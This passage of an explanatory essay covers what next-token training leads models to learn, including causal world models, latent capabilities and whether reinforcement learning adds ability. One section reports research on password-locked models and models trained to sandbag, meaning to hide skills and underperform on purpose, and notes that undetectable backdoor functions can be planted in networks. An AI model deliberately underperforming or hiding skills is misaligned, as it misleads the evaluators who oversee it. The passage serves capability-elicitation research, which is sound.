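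Othello-GPT learned something close to the mechanism because there are far too many possible games to memorise, and no known formula gives the legal moves without tracking the discs. For orbits, a model can use the ellipse instead of the mechanism, since the ellipse is accurate and takes little compute. Next-token training favours a summary of the past that supports good predictions with little compute, and whether this summary matches the mechanism depends on the domain.

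### What adaptable agents must know

Richens and Everitt asked what a system must have learned if it performs well after its environment changes. In their setting, an agent sees some variables and makes a decision, and its score depends on the decision and the state of the environment. An intervention may change any variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and the agent is told which intervention occurred. They proved that if the agent decides optimally under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its decisions determine the complete causal model of all the variables that affect the score. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall when that shortfall is small.

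The proof extracts the causal model by finding where the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor knows that patients have received drug A with probability p and drug B otherwise. Surgery improves the outcome by 3 points on average after drug A and worsens it by 1 point after drug B. The best decision changes when 3p − (1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/4. An observer who sees the doctor switch at this point learns the ratio between the two effects. Repeating this with many mixtures provides enough ratios to reconstruct the causal structure.

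The theorem holds for almost all environments of this kind, but it requires strong assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, the best decision must depend on the environment, and the decision must not affect the variables that determine the score. Prediction tasks meet the last condition, but low loss on the training distribution is not enough to meet the first because it doesn't measure performance after an intervention. In the two-Gaussian example, a predictor can be perfect on the training data and still be wrong about Y when someone sets X.

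Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that act repeatedly. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see the current state, and the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then calculate the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

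√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075.

The method again presents the agent with revealing choices. For example, a robot must use its first action to choose whether it will succeed if a door sticks at most 30 times in 100 attempts or if it sticks more than 30 times. By varying the threshold of 30 until the robot's choice changes, an observer can estimate the rate of sticking that its behaviour implies.

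The result does not hold for myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve in the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect myopic agent's choices give no useful bound on the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, and the same action can be best under many sets of probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the positive result to environments the agent can only partly observe.

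A next-token predictor resembles a myopic agent because its loss scores one token at a time. But it outputs probabilities rather than only the best choice, so the negative theorem does not show that it lacks a world model. If its data list the full state and the action at every step, its predictions estimate the transition probabilities. Othello transcripts come close to this, since the moves determine the board and each random move is a small experiment. Medical records usually fall short because doctors often choose treatments for reasons that the records omit. A model trained to predict recovery from such records may mistake the effect of being seriously ill for the effect of the treatment.

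### Experiments in passive data

A learner that never acts can still receive data about interventions. In the two-Gaussian example, one sentence reporting that Y averaged 1.6 when researchers set X to 2 rules out two of the three mechanisms. Text contains laboratory results, repair instructions, clinical trials and many other accounts of what happened after someone changed something. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore does not prevent a language model from learning about causes, but the model can learn only about interventions for which the text provides evidence.

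Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive learners can also acquire a strategy for experimenting. They trained agents to imitate an expert who first intervened on the variables of an unfamiliar system to find out how they affected each other, and then used the results to reach a goal. At test time, the agents could use this strategy to find causal links that had not occurred in their training data, so they didn't need to have those links stored in their weights.

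Explanations in words also allowed some agents to generalise correctly from data in which two possible causes always occurred together, so that observations alone could not separate them. A language model trained on next-word prediction also used experimental strategies in new cases after seeing a few worked examples with explanations. Lampinen and colleagues caution that active learning can still be much more effective, and that hidden common causes remain a problem for passive learners. Experimental strategies also work only if the model can run experiments during use.

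### What complexity measures can say about mechanisms

K^t and logical depth cannot determine causal direction from observations alone. The three Gaussian mechanisms have programs of nearly the same length and running time, and all three could have produced the same list of pairs. Any measure that depends only on that list gives the same value whichever mechanism produced it.

A limit on a predictor's computation time can help determine whether it could be running the mechanism that produced the data. For planets recorded every six months, a tight limit may exclude a step-by-step simulation of gravity but still allow Kepler's method, so low loss is weak evidence that the predictor has learned the force. If every accurate program within the limit had to track the same internal state, low loss would be much stronger evidence that the predictor tracks that state. But we can rarely prove such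 a requirement for natural data, just as we can rarely prove lower bounds on its logical depth.

The measures become more informative when the data include interventions. For an object on a circular orbit, gravity and the spring-like force give equally short descriptions. If the data also include many releases from rest at different distances, a description based on the wrong force needs corrections to fit the new measurements. With enough releases, these corrections take more bits than stating the correct force law, so the shortest description uses the correct law.

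## What this implies for latent capabilities

A latent capability is one that a model's weights support, or nearly support, but that ordinary use and testing do not show. The model may have a skill but rarely use it, because next-token training teaches it to write what a typical author would write, and most authors in its data did not use the skill. It may have learned the parts of a skill without combining them, so that a little more training completes it. Or it may be able to produce a result only with more compute at run time, such as many attempts or thousands of written steps.

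### Worked solutions that are rare in the data

Next-token training teaches a model both what each kind of text contains and how often it occurs. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* that learning the frequencies can hide a skill completely. Each of their training examples gave 50 random bits and the parity of all 50. A quarter of the examples also listed the running parity after each bit. After nearly 13 million examples, a transformer that always wrote its most probable next token did no better than chance.

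The model had nevertheless learned the rule from the worked examples. When the researchers instead sampled each token from the model's probabilities, it wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and then got the answer right. The rest of the time it guessed, so its overall accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5 per cent. A majority vote over about a hundred sampled answers would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

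A short calculation explains why the most probable text contains no steps. Suppose a share p of the examples has them. A worked solution starts with the first input bit, and a bare answer equals that bit half the time. The first token therefore equals the first input bit with probability (1 + p)/2. Once the model has written this token, the probability that more steps follow is

p ÷ ((1 + p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p),

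which exceeds one half only if p is above 1/3. With p = 1/4 it is 40 per cent, so the model stops after one token and gives the first bit as its answer. The trained transformers changed from failure to success at about the same threshold.

The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In the simplest version, the program discards wrong answers and the model trains on the rest. This keeps all the worked solutions but only half the guesses, so the share of worked solutions rises from p to 2p/(1 + p), and its odds double. One round is enough to pass the threshold from a starting share of a quarter, while a share of one in a thousand would need nine. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100 per cent with a tiny fraction of the examples used before. For a simplified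 model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the procedure is efficient unless worked solutions are exponentially rare.

Multiplication gave similar results. With worked steps in 10 or 25 per cent of the examples, reinforcement learning could raise the accuracy of the most probable answer from almost zero to 100 per cent. But in the hardest setting, with seven-digit numbers and steps in 10 per cent of the examples, none of the three networks learned to produce worked solutions during next-token training, and reinforcement learning then failed too. Reinforcement learning could also fail on parity if it began too early. For it to succeed, the network had to have already learned a usable skill from the worked examples.

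### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide skills. The models imitated a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and a weak model when the password was missing or wrong. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full skill without the password, and it could also unlock skills hidden behind other passwords.

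*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a December 2025 study involving the UK AI Security Institute, found that training on just one correct demonstration restored the full performance of models that other researchers had trained to underperform. The same training sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not reliably show that a model had a hidden skill.

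Quick recovery is good evidence that a skill was already in the weights only if the demonstrations contain too little information to teach it. A few worked examples cannot teach a model to program. But one demonstration that lists the ten secret positions in a sparse parity contains all 33 bits of the rule, so a model that learns the rule from it may have had nothing about the rule in its weights before.

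### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Nobody knows exactly which worked solutions are in the training data of large language models, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or brings out abilities that next-token training already produced. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the answer sets the reward. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

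The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but worse with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

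With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and its reasoning was correct at least once on 24 of them. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the other model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the reasoning was already present in the base model.

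Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the base model's level. The parity experiments would lead us to expect this, since the solutions contain worked steps that the weaker model could not produce.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used more compute at run time instead of extra training. Their method repeatedly picks a random point in a solution, has the base model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to the probabilities the base model gives to both. The aim is to sample whole solutions in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model.

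Sharpening the distribution over whole solutions differs from sharpening each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model starts a solution with token A 40 per cent of the time and always finishes it the same way, and otherwise starts with token B and splits evenly between two endings. The most probable single solution starts with A, and raising each solution's probability to the fourth power and renormalising increases its share to 61 per cent. If we apply the fourth power to the first token alone, the model starts with A only about one time in six.

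On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the method raised a base model's accuracy from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent, compared with 78.5 for reinforcement learning. It generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Sharpening each token separately was enough for much of the gain, reaching 69.0 per cent. On a programming test, the method scored 57.3 per cent, compared with 53.7 for a model whose reinforcement learning had used only mathematics.

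### Replies from 2026

The sampling result did not carry over to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Karan and Du's sampling method did no better overall than always choosing the most probable token. It scored 9.6 per cent against 16.7 on the 2024 problems, and 13.8 against 13.3 on the 2025 problems. The comparison capped responses at 8,192 tokens, and more than a fifth of the sampling method's responses ended without an answer.

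Zhang and colleagues then had both models contribute to the same solution. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, the program used the token from the model trained with reinforcement learning. These substitutions made up about 4 per cent of the text and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the other model always did, recovered 35 per cent. Inserting "Wait" according to a fixed rule reduced accuracy to 4.5 per cent, so the benefit depended on where such words appeared.

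The base model could evidently carry out most of a solution but often took a wrong step. The second model's 4 per cent share still amounted to about 250 choices per solution, since the combined solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens.

The decline in pass@k is also weaker evidence than it first appeared. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that training usually samples only eight attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem one time in eight is already almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems.

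Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training the model began to solve some of them, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total solved within 256 attempts fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder tests. Not every newly solved problem was beyond the base model, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average still fails 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

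Studies of the models' internals also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that this training changes the final output probabilities but not the internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training but clearly positive by the end. Both findings can be true because they concern different parts of the models' internal activity.

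### Parts that training has not yet combined

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew everything in the training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a transformer on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. One rule might replace *ae* with *c*, and another *bc* with *a*. The next-token data showed only one rule at a time. The model later had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one by one took more tokens than that.

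At each of the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 16 problems, with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning that checked only the format and the final letter, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by replacing *bae* directly with *a*. A model trained only to copy successful attempts improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also learned invalid steps that happened to occur in those attempts, whereas reinforcement learning made steps less likely if they were more common in failures than in successes.

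The model reliably developed combined steps only if the next-token data contained runs of several simplifications in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues broke up the runs but kept the number of simplifications the same, the model developed far fewer combined steps, so having every part of a combined step in the data did not ensure that the model learned it.

A similar effect appeared in a language model with 4 billion weights that simplified logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved circuits that were too long for its token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts at each circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 40 circuits per level.

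These experiments settle much of the dispute. Reinforcement learning can build solutions that the base model practically never writes, so it does more than make existing solutions more frequent. But it built them from parts that the base model had already learned. Also, 60 per cent of the training problems came from the easiest level, where the base model could solve half the test problems within 64 attempts. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that when reinforcement learning creates a capability, it does so together with search, interaction or new information.

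### When a latent capability is unlikely

If a regularity takes a lot of compute to find, and the training data contain neither easier instances nor worked steps, next-token training is unlikely to have left it latent in the weights.

The first premise is about how much compute it takes to find the rule from the data, given the architecture and starting weights in question. K^t and logical depth do not measure this. Better evidence includes a proof for the relevant kind of training, a security assumption about a cipher, or measurements showing that the compute needed grows steeply with problem size. The compute needed must also be far more than the training run uses. If it is only twice as much, a run twice as long could find the rule.

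The second premise is easy to check in a laboratory dataset but very hard to check in a large collection of text. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) shows how much can depend on it. In the paper's task, a model is given the links of two chains in arbitrary order and a starting point on one of them, and must name the end of that chain. If enough of the training problems start near the end, reinforcement learning on final answers teaches a simplified one-layer transformer to follow the links one at a time, and it can then solve problems that start further away. Without such problems, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged even after exponentially long training.

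The argument also assumes that a failed search leaves little for later training to build on. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that in reinforcement learning, a model receives no reward signal if it never produces a correct solution. Even correct answers may not help. A model that guesses a sparse parity is right half the time, but rewarding its correct guesses gives gradient descent nearly the same flat signal as before.

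Hidden progress is one exception. As with sparse parity, weights can move towards a rule long before predictions improve, so a run that stops just before the loss drops leaves a capability that a little more training would complete. This weakens the argument mainly when the compute needed to find the rule is close to the training budget. If the search would take a billion times longer than the run, the run is very unlikely to have stopped just before the loss dropped.

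Unexpected transfer is a more serious problem because the easier instances may come from a different subject. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) lists several studies in which reinforcement learning on games or puzzles improved results on reasoning tests. In the circuit experiment, the model also correctly applied a simplification to 7 of 9 circuits, though it had never seen or needed that simplification in training. But transfer is far from automatic. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training with tools, but without mathematics, left the number of solved mathematics problems unchanged at 84, with three gained and three lost.

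For natural data, we can seldom be sure of the second premise, because a model may transfer what it learned from other subjects. Transfer matters much less for a random cipher key. Training on other subjects can teach a model general methods of attack, but it provides no information about the key's 128 random bits.

The argument limits what training stored or nearly completed, but not what a model can work out at run time from new information with enough compute. For example, the attacks that language models worked out from cipher specifications did not have to be in the weights beforehand. Forbidding written steps does not rule out run-time reasoning, since current models solve some hard problems without them.

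Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who knows a secret can plant a function in a network so that no efficient test can detect the function. This does not contradict the argument, because the planter puts the secret directly into the weights, so the network never has to learn it through training.

### What a flat loss curve or a failed test shows

A flat loss curve may mean that the data are noise, that they contain a rule training will never find, or that training is about to find one. The model may also already have a skill that barely affects the average loss. If one parity example in a million includes 50 running parities, learning to predict them all lowers the loss by 50 bits on that example but by only 0.00005 bits per example on average. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that loss can predict later performance poorly, and that the probability a model already gives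 to good answers is a better predictor. An evaluator who suspects a hidden rule should therefore test the rare cases separately and check whether the weights are still changing systematically.

We also can't conclude much from a failed test until we know how the model produced its answers. In the parity experiment, the model scored at chance when it always chose the most probable token, but random sampling would have revealed the rule. If 1,024 independent attempts at a problem all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that the model's success rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The rate could still be one in a thousand, and from there nine rounds of the parity procedure would make worked solutions the model's default. The 0.3 per cent bound also applies only to the prompt, token limit and sampling method used in the test.

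More attempts, longer written solutions and different opening words can reveal skills that a model rarely shows. An evaluator has to train the model to look for component skills that it has not yet combined, using demonstrations or a range of problems that includes easy ones. If performance rises, the training itself may have taught the skill, so the evaluator should give the same training to a similar model known to lack it. If the first model improves much faster, this suggests that its weights already contained most of what it needed.

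If these methods all fail, how much we can conclude depends on what we know about the data and the rule. If the data contain only blocks encrypted with a randomly chosen key of a secure cipher, we can be confident that next-token training did not put the key into the weights. For a skill in mathematics or programming, the data almost certainly contain related problems and partial solutions. Repeated failure makes it less likely that the model is close to having such a skill, but another prompt, more compute at run time or a better choice of easy problems might still bring it out.
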